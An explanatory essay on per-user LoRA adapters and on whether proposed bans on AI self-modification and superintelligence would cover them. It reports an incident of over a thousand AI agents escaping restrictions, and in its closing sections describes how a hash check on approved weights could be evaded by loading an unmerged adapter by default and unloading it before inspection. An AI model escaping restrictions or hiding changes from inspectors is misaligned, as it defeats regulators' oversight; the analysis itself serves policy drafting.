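# Per-user adapters and bans on AI self-modification

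## How a model is adapted to one user without changing its shared weights

A per-user adapter is a small file of trained numbers that changes how a large language model responds to one person or business customer. The provider keeps a single copy of the model, shared by all users, and trains the adapter on that user's data. When the user sends a request, the server loads the adapter alongside the model and computes the answer from both. The model's own weights stay the same, but the user gets different answers from those the released model would give because the adapter has been trained further. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would forbid AI systems to modify or improve themselves, and a ban worded around changes to a model's weights leaves open whether adding an adapter counts as modifying the AI.

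A language model consists of a file of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. The program turns each word or piece of a word (a token) into a list of numbers, passes the lists through several dozen layers of multiplication by tables of weights, and produces a probability for every possible next token. To train the model, the developer runs it on text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. To deploy the model, the developer copies the finished file to servers, where processing users' requests does not change the weights. When a chatbot refers to last week's conversation, the software has usually added a saved note to its input.

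A developer who wants a model to behave differently can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The training can use examples of the desired output (supervised fine-tuning) or scores given to the model's own outputs (reinforcement learning). Ordinary fine-tuning of either kind adjusts every weight, so it produces a new file as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each version takes up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred versions take up about 35 terabytes. Adapters exist largely to reduce this storage requirement.

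### Low-rank adaptation, step by step

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) made that calculation for GPT-3 in *LoRA* and proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to avoid the problem. LoRA is now the most common kind of adapter. It works on one weight matrix at a time.

Take a matrix W with d rows and k columns. It receives a list x of k numbers and produces a list Wx of d numbers. LoRA freezes W, meaning that training may no longer touch it, and puts two thin matrices beside it. A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is a small number that the developer picks. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be summed, and the adapted layer behaves as if its matrix were

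W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that sets how strongly the addition counts. Dividing by r keeps the early steps of training about equally large whatever r is. Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds only zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base. Training then runs as usual, except that every correction lands on A and B.

The number r is the rank. Matrix A reduces the k incoming numbers to r, and B expands those to d, so the adapter's contribution at this weight matrix depends only on those r numbers. At rank 1, the adapter computes one number from the input and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the output.

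A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters, so the adapter has 65,536 in total, or one for every 256 weights in the frozen matrix.

An adapter's total size depends on which of the model's matrices it covers. Each layer of a modern language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Their GPT-3 adapter, with rank 4 on two of the four attention matrices in each layer, took up 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the model's size. Later practice has moved toward adapting all the matrices in both parts. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, adapters on attention alone did clearly worse than adapters on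 the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of parameters. In the Llama family of models, adapting both parts fully means adapting seven matrices per layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

On Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab calculated this by adding the input and output lengths of every matrix and multiplying the total by the rank. At rank 256, the adapter has 0.7 billion parameters, almost a tenth as many as the base model. People usually set LoRA adapters up to be small, but the method doesn't require it.

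Other adapters do not change the weight matrices at all. Prefix tuning trains a few lists of numbers that sit ahead of the user's text as if they were extra words, which leaves less room for input. Bias-only tuning trains just the constants that layers add after multiplying, about 0.1 million of the 125 million parameters in one small model that Hu and colleagues used for comparison. Some methods add a trained vector to the activations, the intermediate lists of numbers passed between layers. An older design inserts small extra layers between the existing ones, which slows the model. Hu and colleagues measured 20 to 30 percent more time per pass for a single short input on a mid-sized GPT-2. These differences matter for anyone drafting a rule, because biases are part of the model's own weights in a way that a prefix is not, though a provider can store either as a separate file per user.

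### Many adapters on one server

A provider can merge a finished LoRA adapter into the model by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as ordinary weights. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but it serves only the user whose adapter was merged. Per-user services therefore need the other arrangement, in which the provider keeps A and B separate from W and adds their contribution at each request.

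In outline, each request includes the name of an adapter, which the server fetches from storage if it is not already in memory. The server groups the request with others that arrived at about the same time, from other users with other adapters, and multiplies the whole group by the shared matrix W together. For each request, it also computes that user's own BAx, which takes little computation because A and B are thin, and adds it to the result. The server repeats these steps at the next layer, without ever holding a complete set of weights for any one user.

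This is now a standard feature of serving software. Thinking Machines Lab says that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have it built in, and NVIDIA supports mixed batches of this kind in NIM, its packaged software for serving models. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI workloads, has customers put their adapters in cloud storage. Its servers load them on demand, with an optional limit on how many each server copy holds at once. *Per-User Multi-LoRA*, a set of personal research notes and so a weak source, gives 10 to 100 megabytes as the typical size of an adapter for a model of 7 billion weights, and cites a demonstration with 2,000 adapters on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Adapter size limits how many fit, and Morris and colleagues note that ten times as many fit if each is a tenth of the size.

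### From a user's data to a loaded file, and back

Adaptation starts with a record of what the user has done, such as reviews written, articles tagged, or drafts corrected. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) gives the standard formulation. For each user, training seeks the addition ΔW to the frozen base weights that minimizes the supervised fine-tuning loss on that user's history so far. The method's main drawback is that every user needs a separate training run.

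A user's raw history is seldom in the right form for training, so somebody has to turn it into pairs of input and desired output. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that rewrites AI-edited text in the user's style. In each pair, the input is a machine-styled version of a passage and the desired output is the user's original. Only the user's words count toward the loss, because counting the machine-styled words too would train the adapter to produce the prose it is meant to remove.

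The training usually happens on a server. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on a phone is difficult because memory is limited. High-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes for everything they do, one representative phone-sized model takes up 3.2 of them after compression, and training needs far more memory than answering. The Google team therefore avoids training on the phone by using a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Google trains the hypernetwork once, on data from many users. On the phone, it takes in samples of the owner's writing and produces a finished A and B for every matrix to be adapted. The phone stores them and attaches them whenever the owner makes a query.

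To save space, the hypernetwork processes the writing samples with the phone's own language model, which has a special adapter attached. The model being personalized therefore does part of the computing that produces its own adapter. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "self-modification" than a provider's training run is, even though engineers fixed the procedure in advance. Augenstein and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach "modifies the 'target' base LLM via weights", but in their experiments section they group it with methods that "never modify the base LLM's weights".

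A personal adapter is easy to delete. The provider erases the file, and the user's next request runs on W alone. Even a merged adapter can be subtracted from the weights if someone has kept A and B. But erasing the adapter does not erase the user history it was built from, which remains in the provider's logs under whatever rules apply there. It also does not change any shared component that the user's data helped train. For example, Augenstein and colleagues want to include real users' data, with privacy protections, when training a production hypernetwork. If a user contributed data and later deleted their personal adapter, that shared network would not change.

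### How much a private adapter adds

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, at Samsung Semiconductor and Rice University. They took Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and six tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark that gives each user's past behavior and asks the model to predict what the same user did next. Most of the tasks had about 100 test users. The private adapters had 4.19 million parameters each, which is the 4,096-by-4,096 example above 64 times over. Three of the tasks have answers that a program can simply mark:

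| Set-up | Movie tagging (accuracy) | News categories (accuracy) | Rating prediction (mean error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.032 | 0.355 | 1.342 |
| Trained on the task, same for all users | 0.470 | 0.783 | 0.221 |
| The same, plus user history retrieved into the input | 0.552 | 0.817 | 0.216 |
| The same, plus a private LoRA per user | 0.619 | 0.801 | 0.181 |
| Shared modules plus eight numbers per user | 0.645 | 0.822 | 0.152 |

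Most of the improvement over the base model came from training that was the same for every user. The private adapter then added 15 points on movie tags, where users' tastes in labeling evidently differ, but under 2 on news categories, where pasting the user's history into the input worked better than the adapter.

The last row is the method that Sui and colleagues propose. To test how much of each private adapter is personal, they took the adapters of one group of users and extracted the 32 output directions that accounted for most of their effect. Between 54 and 68 percent of the content of other users' adapters lay in the same directions, compared with less than 1 percent for 32 random directions. Because people's adapters overlap so much, the researchers trained a bank of 32 small LoRA modules for the whole population and just eight numbers for each user. For each query, the system chooses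 and weights four of the modules based on the user's history. The user's eight numbers, which take up 16 bytes, steer corrections added to the activations. For 1,024 users, the whole arrangement needs about 151 megabytes, including the shared modules, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters.

In the eight-number design, the personal part is about as big as a saved preference. Trained modules shared by all users do nearly all of the adapting, in a mixture that changes from query to query. This complicates the idea that each user has one adapter file, because a regulator who asked to see "the user's adapter" would get 16 bytes that mean nothing without the shared modules.

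Augenstein and colleagues tested longer writing, using Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and titles for scholarly articles, on two Gemma models of 1 and 2 billion weights. They compared LoRAs from the hypernetwork with LoRAs trained separately for each user and with examples placed in the input, and scored each method by how many words its output shared with the user's actual text. The hypernetwork scored best or nearly best in every set-up. On reviews and posts, it scored higher than a single shared adapter for more than three quarters of users in almost all configurations. Scholarly titles were hard to personalize by any method. The researchers expect the hypernetwork to work poorly for people unlike any user in its training data, because it relies on similarity to those users. They think only individual training would help such people much.

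Both studies used models far smaller than those behind today's leading assistants, and both scored how closely the model matched the user's past choices. These scores don't show whether an adapter also changed what the model would refuse or how truthful it was.

### Who trains adapters in 2026

Several companies sell this to businesses today. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service for training custom models on customers' own data, starting from open models with between 4 billion and 1 trillion weights. The company runs the hardware, including code written for LoRA, and stores the results, while customers own the content. It lists the basic operations that customers call and describes one as "Update weights". Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* describes how to upload an adapter and run it on Cloudflare's machines. Weights & Biases' *Use Serverless LoRA Inference*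 covers adapters that customers train or upload. Nebius serves customers' adapters and bills by the token. Fireworks AI offers its own LoRA tuning and also hosts adapters trained elsewhere.

In all of these, the customer is a developer or an organization, and one adapter may serve a product with thousands of users. Judging by public documentation, an adapter for each individual consumer is still a research design. The big assistants personalize with text. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes ChatGPT remembering details about its users and Claude Code taking notes on their preferences and feedback. It also introduces First Person Labs, a startup that wants to go further than either.

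Training can also improve how a model uses notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on how to use a fixed set of notes raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points across the company's benchmarks, and that the gains lasted when the notes changed. Android already includes some of the software needed for personal adapters. Its AICore service, through which apps reach the phone's built-in model, supports LoRA as its way of adapting that model, and Google's researchers designed their hypernetwork to fit it.

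## What proposed self-modification bans prohibit

Most of the main proposals to ban self-improving AI define what is prohibited by what a system can do, and some by who or what makes the change. None uses a change in a model's weights as the test, and none mentions adapters in its operative text. An ordinary per-user adapter, which a provider's training program produces from one user's history, would fall outside nearly all of them. Any doubt is about how to read a few words, such as "its own" and "explicit".

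### The texts and where they stand

The broadest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like any unpassed bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Casar hopes to follow it in the next Congress with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which might attract some Republicans, according to Del Schlangen's November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

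Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to a self-modification ban in the plain sense. Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the bill in late September 2026, before introducing it (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The wording below comes from that summary and may differ from the bill's.

Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Noncompliance would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes an AI system's potential to independently modify or enhance its own functions in ways that get around human control, but the bill does not forbid self-modification. The definition would mainly affect what the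 government studies. According to Congress Docket, another tracking site, the program would help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and of losing human oversight.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a superintelligence bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister to back it and that the government declined. Bills from individual members seldom become law, because Parliament gives them little time (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

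Much of the vocabulary comes from three other documents that have no legal force. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement of "red lines" at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. Later that year, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years. In 2025, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

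| Text | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 (US) | No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | Introduced in the Senate, September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | No recursive self-improvement, and no model may alter its own "core objectives, containment or shutdown controls" | Planned as of September 29, 2026 |
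| S. 2938 (US) | Defines superintelligence partly by its potential to modify its own functions | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025; no later action listed |
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | No "development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" | Introduced September 8, 2026; second reading set for November 13; government opposed |
| Beijing statement | No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Scientists' statement, 2024 |
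| *A Narrow Path* | No AIs that improve other AIs | Policy plan, 2024 |
| MIRI draft agreement | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and no further training of a finished model above 10²³ | Draft treaty, 2025 |

### When the trigger is a capability

S. 5493 would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. It defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, as Schlangen reports in Reason. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors listed as a banned ability when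 they announced the bill. A system with any one of these characteristics would be illegal, even if its developer used it only internally.

An adapter that makes a model write like its user has none of these traits. The bill would apply to the adapted system as a whole, so the relevant capabilities are those of the base model and adapter together. If a company trained an adapter on its own AI research code, and the adapted model could then run experiments that the base model could not, that system might have the first trait. The same would be true if the company had got the same result with a long set of written instructions.

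Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the definition of superintelligence to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or greater performance across a broad range of tasks. Training an adapter is one of the easiest ways to modify a model. If an adapter could bring a base model up to the prohibited level, the base model would count as superintelligence even before anyone trained the adapter. The provider would be breaking the law by having the base model, and the adapter would only be evidence of the violation.

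A provider that lets customers train adapters on a very capable model would have to know what the best of those adapters could bring out. How hard it has to look would depend on what counts as "easily". A few dollars of training on public examples would surely count. The word fits less well if a customer needs a rare dataset and a team of specialists.

The British bill also prohibits a class of system, so a personal adapter matters only if it brings a system into that class. ControlAI wanted a broader law, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a text that would also "monitor and restrict the precursors" of superintelligence. The purposes clause of an earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, likewise adds monitoring and restriction, "including prohibition" in some cases, to the aim of preventing superintelligence. Arguing for the bill in PoliticsHome, Sobel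 treats self-improvement as one consequence of building superintelligence, predicting that such a system will "resist shutdown, self-improve, and self-replicate". On that view, a ban on superintelligence prevents the dangerous kind of self-improvement without having to define it.

### When the trigger is AI working on AI

*A Narrow Path* would forbid AIs that improve other AIs, and S. 5493's first precursor partly overlaps with that ban. Under both, it matters how the provider makes the adapter. Usually, the training program is conventional software that engineers wrote, so no AI is improving another.

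Google's hypernetwork is harder to classify because it is a trained network that produces adapters to improve another network. Read literally, a ban on AIs that improve AIs would cover it, along with the common practice of having one model write training examples for another. ControlAI's plan is meant to keep AI research from speeding up until people can no longer follow it, and neither practice is an example of that. A drafter could exclude the hypernetwork by adding a condition about general capability or the pace of research. The phrase "greatly accelerate" in S. 5493 partly serves this purpose, since a network that turns writing samples into a style adapter does not greatly accelerate AI research.

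But "automate", the other verb in that clause, has no such qualifier. A prosecutor who read it literally could call a pipeline that trains a thousand adapters a night automated AI development. A better reading is that the clause covers the process of research and development, while the pipeline repeats a procedure that people have already researched and developed. A court would probably accept that reading, but the distinction would be easier to rely on if the bill stated it.

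### When the trigger is a system changing itself

Two of the American texts use language close to the everyday meaning of self-modification. The proposal in Khanna's summary would ban models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own" until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. S. 5493 lists a system's ability to modify its own functions.

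An ordinary adapter does not meet the trigger in Khanna's wording, for two reasons. The model does not start the training or choose its data, so it is not acting on its own. An adapter also mostly cannot change the things on the list, since containment and shutdown controls are usually software on the provider's servers. "Core objectives" is a vaguer term. An engineer cannot read a language model's objectives directly from its file, so an inspector would have to infer them from its behavior. An adapter that changed what a model is willing to do for anyone who asks might arguably change a core objective, while one that learned to shorten a user's emails would not. Even if a core objective did change, the provider would have made the change, unless the model had brought it about.

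S. 5493 is broader because it bans the capacity for self-modification, even if a system never uses it. Today's agents can write and run code, and companies such as Thinking Machines Lab sell fine-tuning as a service that code can call. An agent with an account on such a service, and permission to switch to whatever it has trained, can arguably modify its own functions. On this reading, it would have the banned capacity before it trained any adapter. A system with the same weights but without the account and permission would not. Whether the bill bans a system therefore depends on what the provider connects to the model, and a personal adapter that the provider trains and loads does not give the model the banned capacity.

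The phone version of Google's method is closer to what a ban would prohibit, because the phone's own language model does part of the computing that produces its adapter. But engineers set the procedure, and the owner's writing supplies the content. Whether this counts depends on whether "modify its own functions" requires some initiative by the system or only that the computing happens inside it. A drafter who wanted to require initiative could borrow Khanna's phrase "on their own".

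### When the trigger is missing human approval

The Beijing statement would allow an AI system to improve itself if people explicitly approve and assist. Its red line also covers making new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so calling the adapted model a new system would not exempt it.

The requirement of explicit approval could mean that somebody must approve the training pipeline, its data and its limits, or that somebody must approve each adapter. Ordinary adapters easily meet the requirement under the first reading, because a provider's engineers approve and run the training. But a service with a million users might retrain their adapters every week without anyone checking the results. The second reading would make per-user adapters impractical at scale, since only the users have time to approve their own adapters, and they are in no position to check them.

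The scientists were proposing a limit for governments and companies to work from, and left open details such as who must approve self-improvement. Khanna's proposal would require approval from a federal agency. Self-improvement without that approval would be illegal even if every engineer in the company had agreed to it. A per-user adapter would need approval only if it first met one of Khanna's other triggers.

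### When the trigger is the amount of training

MIRI's draft is the only one of these texts that deals with fine-tuning directly. It limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and counts further training of a finished model as well as the original run. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning.

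A personal adapter comes nowhere near these numbers. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, as a rule of thumb, and slightly less for an adapter because the frozen weights need no corrections. One pass through a million tokens of a user's writing, on a model of 8 billion weights, takes about

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ operations.

That is 1/200,000 of the level at which monitoring starts. If inspectors added up the adapters of a million such users, the total would be about 5 × 10²², which is high enough to be monitored but still below the post-training ceiling. Whether the adapters are monitored would therefore depend on how the draft defines a single training run. An adapter and a fully retrained model count the same toward the limit if they took the same amount of computing. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence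 closer, because better methods would make a fixed limit on computing less and less effective.

### Recursive self-improvement as a legal term

Casar's slogan for the next Congress is "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. A ban would need to define the term, which Reason defines as AI that iteratively designs and builds better AI. Under this definition, the system doing the improving need not be the one being improved. A model can write the code for its successor, test it and help train it while its own weights never change. The process is recursive because the successor then does the same for the next model.

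An ordinary per-user adapter makes a model better at serving one person, for example at answering their emails. This is not recursive self-improvement, because the adapted model does not help design or train the next model.

Schlangen objects in Reason that S. 5493 uses the phrase once and never defines it. The bill's scope instead depends on its list of precursors, which Schlangen reads as already covering the leading companies' current models. The sponsors' own September press release supports that reading, describing today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI and to hack into computers. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the use of AI in research and development accounted for most of the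 acceleration. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" doesn't depend on the size of the speedup. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The criticism is right about the text, but the breadth may not be a mistake. Sanders and Casar say they want to stop today's frontier development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The incident became known in July 2026, and OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover it. The press release also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and argues that none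 has taken meaningful steps to do so. If dangerous systems already exist, a law that covers only future ones comes too late. However, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call.

Broad wording also makes the bans harder to evade. A company can rename a process or divide it among several models, so a list of abilities is harder to design around than a list of methods. The sponsors plainly have evasion in mind, since the penalties in their summary also apply to attempts to "circumvent" the bans. But broad wording burdens people doing things the sponsors don't object to. Under a criminal statute, a company that personalizes an email assistant would want to know beforehand that it isn't modifying an AI's functions in the prohibited sense. The sponsors could give it that assurance with a definition of a few lines, without giving up their case against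 the frontier labs.

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would monitor self-improvement rather than ban it. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act concerns how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models", according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. "Subsequent" suggests the next generation of models rather than an adapter on the present one. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, takes up the UN human rights chief's demand that countries press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. The demand doesn't define recursive self-improvement, which leaves the definition to whoever writes the rule.

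### Why a drafter might use the weights as the test

A ban could therefore be based on weight changes, but none of these texts proposes one. It might read: "No person may operate a deployed AI model whose weights have changed since its approval, unless the regulator has approved the change." There are decent reasons to want such a ban.

The best reason to ban any change to a model's weights is that an inspector can check compliance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing one weight in the file produces a completely different hash. The developer gives the regulator the hash of the approved model. Later, an inspector computes the hash of the file on the company's servers and compares the two. The check takes minutes, even for a file of several hundred gigabytes, and the inspector doesn't have to judge what the model can do or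 what its objectives are.

By contrast, to measure how much of a company's research its AI does, the Whitesides bill would let federal evaluators ask for the company's internal metrics, including estimates of the work that AI completed without human review. The company makes these estimates by its own method, so they are useful, but it would be hard to send someone to prison based on them.

Safety tests also apply to a particular set of weights. S. 5493 would require federal approval before deployment, and Khanna's bill would have an agency license training and deployment. If the weights changed after testing under either bill, as they would in a model that learned continuously from its conversations, the test results would no longer describe the model the company runs. Requiring the weights to stay as approved would keep the deployed model the same as the one the regulator tested, and the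 developer could still train a new version in the lab and submit that.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, begins its definition of an AI model with the model's set of parameters, meaning its weights and similar trained numbers. If the model is its parameters, modifying the model naturally means changing them. The draft also counts as AI systems those that can "learn from experience" and improve when exposed to data. Under that definition, a rule against any AI that gets better with data would cover much of machine learning, which is another reason to choose a narrower test.

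However, the test misses recursive self-improvement in Casar's sense, since an AI can design its successor without changing its own weights, and it misses changes that come from notes, instructions and new tools. It can also flag harmless changes. A provider that compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely changes almost every number in the file, often with little effect on the answers, and the hash changes just as it would after a thorough retraining. A weight-based ban would need to be paired with a rule about automated research and a procedure for approving harmless changes quickly.

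A provider can load a different per-user adapter for every request without changing the base file. An inspector who checks the file's hash can confirm that it matches the approved version, but not which other trained parameters helped produce an answer. To cover those parameters, the drafter would have to define "weights" to include everything the server loads with the approved file.

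## Whether adding an adapter counts as changing the weights

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show that a provider can give a user exactly the same answers whether it alters the base file or leaves it intact.

Suppose the frozen matrix W is the identity, which returns every input unchanged. The adapter consists of the column B = (2, 0) and the row A = (0, 1), the scaling constant α/r is 1, and the input is x = (1, 1).

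A provider that merges the adapter first computes BA, which has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and adds it to W. The merged matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and multiplying it by x gives (3, 1). A provider that leaves the adapter unmerged multiplies x by W, which gives (1, 1). It separately multiplies x by A, which gives 1, and multiplies that by B, which gives (2, 0). Adding the two results also gives (3, 1).

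The same holds for any matrices and any input, because (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax). If the two routes give the same output at every layer, they give the same output for the whole model. The provider that merged the adapter now has a file with a new hash, while the other provider still has the approved file, with four extra numbers stored alongside it.

However, computers round their results, which matters a good deal for a small adapter. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If an adapter adds 0.002 to a weight of 1, merging rounds the sum back to 1, so the change is lost. An unmerged adapter keeps the change because the server computes the adapter's contribution separately, and small amounts from thousands of weights can add up before the server adds them to the larger numbers from the original weights.

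In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this loss on Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. Their LoRA was deliberately small and corrected a few habits in long coding tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed. Merging it into the BF16 weights changed only 2.6 percent of the weights it covered. About two thirds of the update was lost, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, 93 percent was lost, and the weights stored in 4 bits did not change. The team also trained a comparison adapter in the standard way on the same data, and it lost most of its benchmark gain when merged.

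*Sol-H3* (2026), a paper on speeding up a video generator, includes an example in which merging the adapter changed the scene and left grid-like patterns around some butterflies. But Morris and colleagues used merged weights throughout their reinforcement learning and found a negligible difference from the unmerged model. The merged and unmerged versions are mathematically the same function and usually behave similarly in practice, but a very small adapter can lose most of its effect when merged. In that case, the unmerged version behaves less like the base model, even though only merging changes the weight file.

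### Three tests and six cases

A drafter could define modification in at least three ways. Under a base-file test, a provider modifies a model when the stored base file changes. Under a parameter test, it does so when any trained parameter used to produce an output is changed, added or removed, wherever the provider keeps it. Under a behavior test, it does so when the deployed system responds differently to the same inputs.

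| Case | Base file changes? | Trained parameters in use change? | Behavior changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged per-user adapter | No | Yes | Yes, for one user |
| The same adapter merged into a private copy | Yes in the copy, no in the original | Yes | Yes, for one user |
| One adapter loaded for every user | No | Yes | Yes, for everyone |
| Adapter generated by another network from a user's profile | No | Unclear, since nobody trained these numbers directly | Yes, for one user |
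| Trained prefix | No | Yes | Yes, for whoever gets the prefix |
| Plain-text memory file | No | No | Yes, for one user |

A test of whether the base file has changed must specify which file it means. When a provider merges a user's adapter into a private copy of the model, the approved original stays unaltered on the provider's disk, but the user's answers come from the copy. A sensible rule would apply to the file that the server runs. Even then, the merged copy would count as a modification and the unmerged adapter would not, although the user gets practically the same answers from both. Such a rule would hardly affect providers of per-user services, because they already leave adapters unmerged to save memory.

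It is unclear whether a generated adapter counts as "trained". *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* describes a hypernetwork, similar to Google's, that generates an adapter from a profile combining a summary of the user's history with the past interactions most relevant to the current request. The same person can therefore get a different adapter for each question. The hypernetwork's weights are trained parameters, but they stay the same for everyone. The adapter is one of its outputs, as a sentence is an output of a language model. A provider could plausibly argue that no trained parameter had changed.

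A drafter can close this gap by writing "trained or generated". But a regulator could not individually approve adapters that each exist for only one request, so it would have to approve the generator and test a sample of its adapters.

A trained prefix falls between an adapter and text. Its numbers go into the key-value cache, where the server stores the intermediate results of reading a prompt, but they come from training rather than from reading words. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) describes how to make one from a collection of documents. The model writes questions and answers about each part of the collection, and training then adjusts the prefix until the model answers with the prefix alone much as it does with the documents in its prompt. The finished prefix takes up a tenth to a hundredth as much space as the original text. The model's weights stay frozen, so a base-file test would detect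 no change, while a parameter test would treat the prefix like an adapter.

Under the behavior test, all six cases count as modifications, and so do many other changes. Providers regularly edit the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and each edit changes what users get. Without a threshold, every such edit would count as a modification.

The test also needs a definition of "input". If the input is only what the user types, a memory file changes the system's behavior, because the same message gets a different answer. If the input is all the text that reaches the model, the memory file is part of the input, and each input still leads to the same output. A provider could then call the adapter an input too, since A and B are also numbers that the serving software reads in with a request. To prevent that, the definition would have to limit inputs to what the user submits,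 or at least to text.

### A different model behind an unchanged file

The base-file test fails worst when a provider loads one adapter for every user. Suppose a regulator has approved a model and recorded its hash. The provider then trains an adapter that makes the model more willing to help with requests it used to refuse, and sets the server to load it by default. From then on, no user talks to the approved model, but the hash still matches. The provider can also unload the adapter before an inspector runs any other test and load it again afterwards.

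A provider can use an adapter to turn W into any other matrix M of the same shape by setting B to M − W and A to the identity, so that W + BA = M. Such an adapter is at least as big as W, but the base-file test doesn't limit size. By doing this for every matrix, a provider could in effect run a different model with the same architecture. The approved file would still be used in every calculation, but the adapters would cancel out its weights.

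An adapter doesn't need to be that large to change a model for everyone. Sandha and colleagues got around the rounding problem by rounding the merged weights at every step of training, so that they trained on the numbers they would release. The weights they adapted moved by about 0.003 percent overall. The released model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, compared with 60.7 for the base model. Their company, Abacus.AI, published the merged weights, so a hash would reveal the change. A provider that wanted a similar improvement without changing the hash could leave its adapter unmerged, which would also avoid losses from rounding.

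Limiting the exemption to per-user adapters would not close the loophole by itself, because the provider could put the same change into every user's adapter. Separate adapters also tend to have a lot in common anyway. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters that a single network had generated for different skills. The average similarity between two of them was 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and only 11.6 percent of their content, by squared size, was specific to the skill. An inspector would have to look for the part that a million personal adapters share to tell whether they amounted to one general change.

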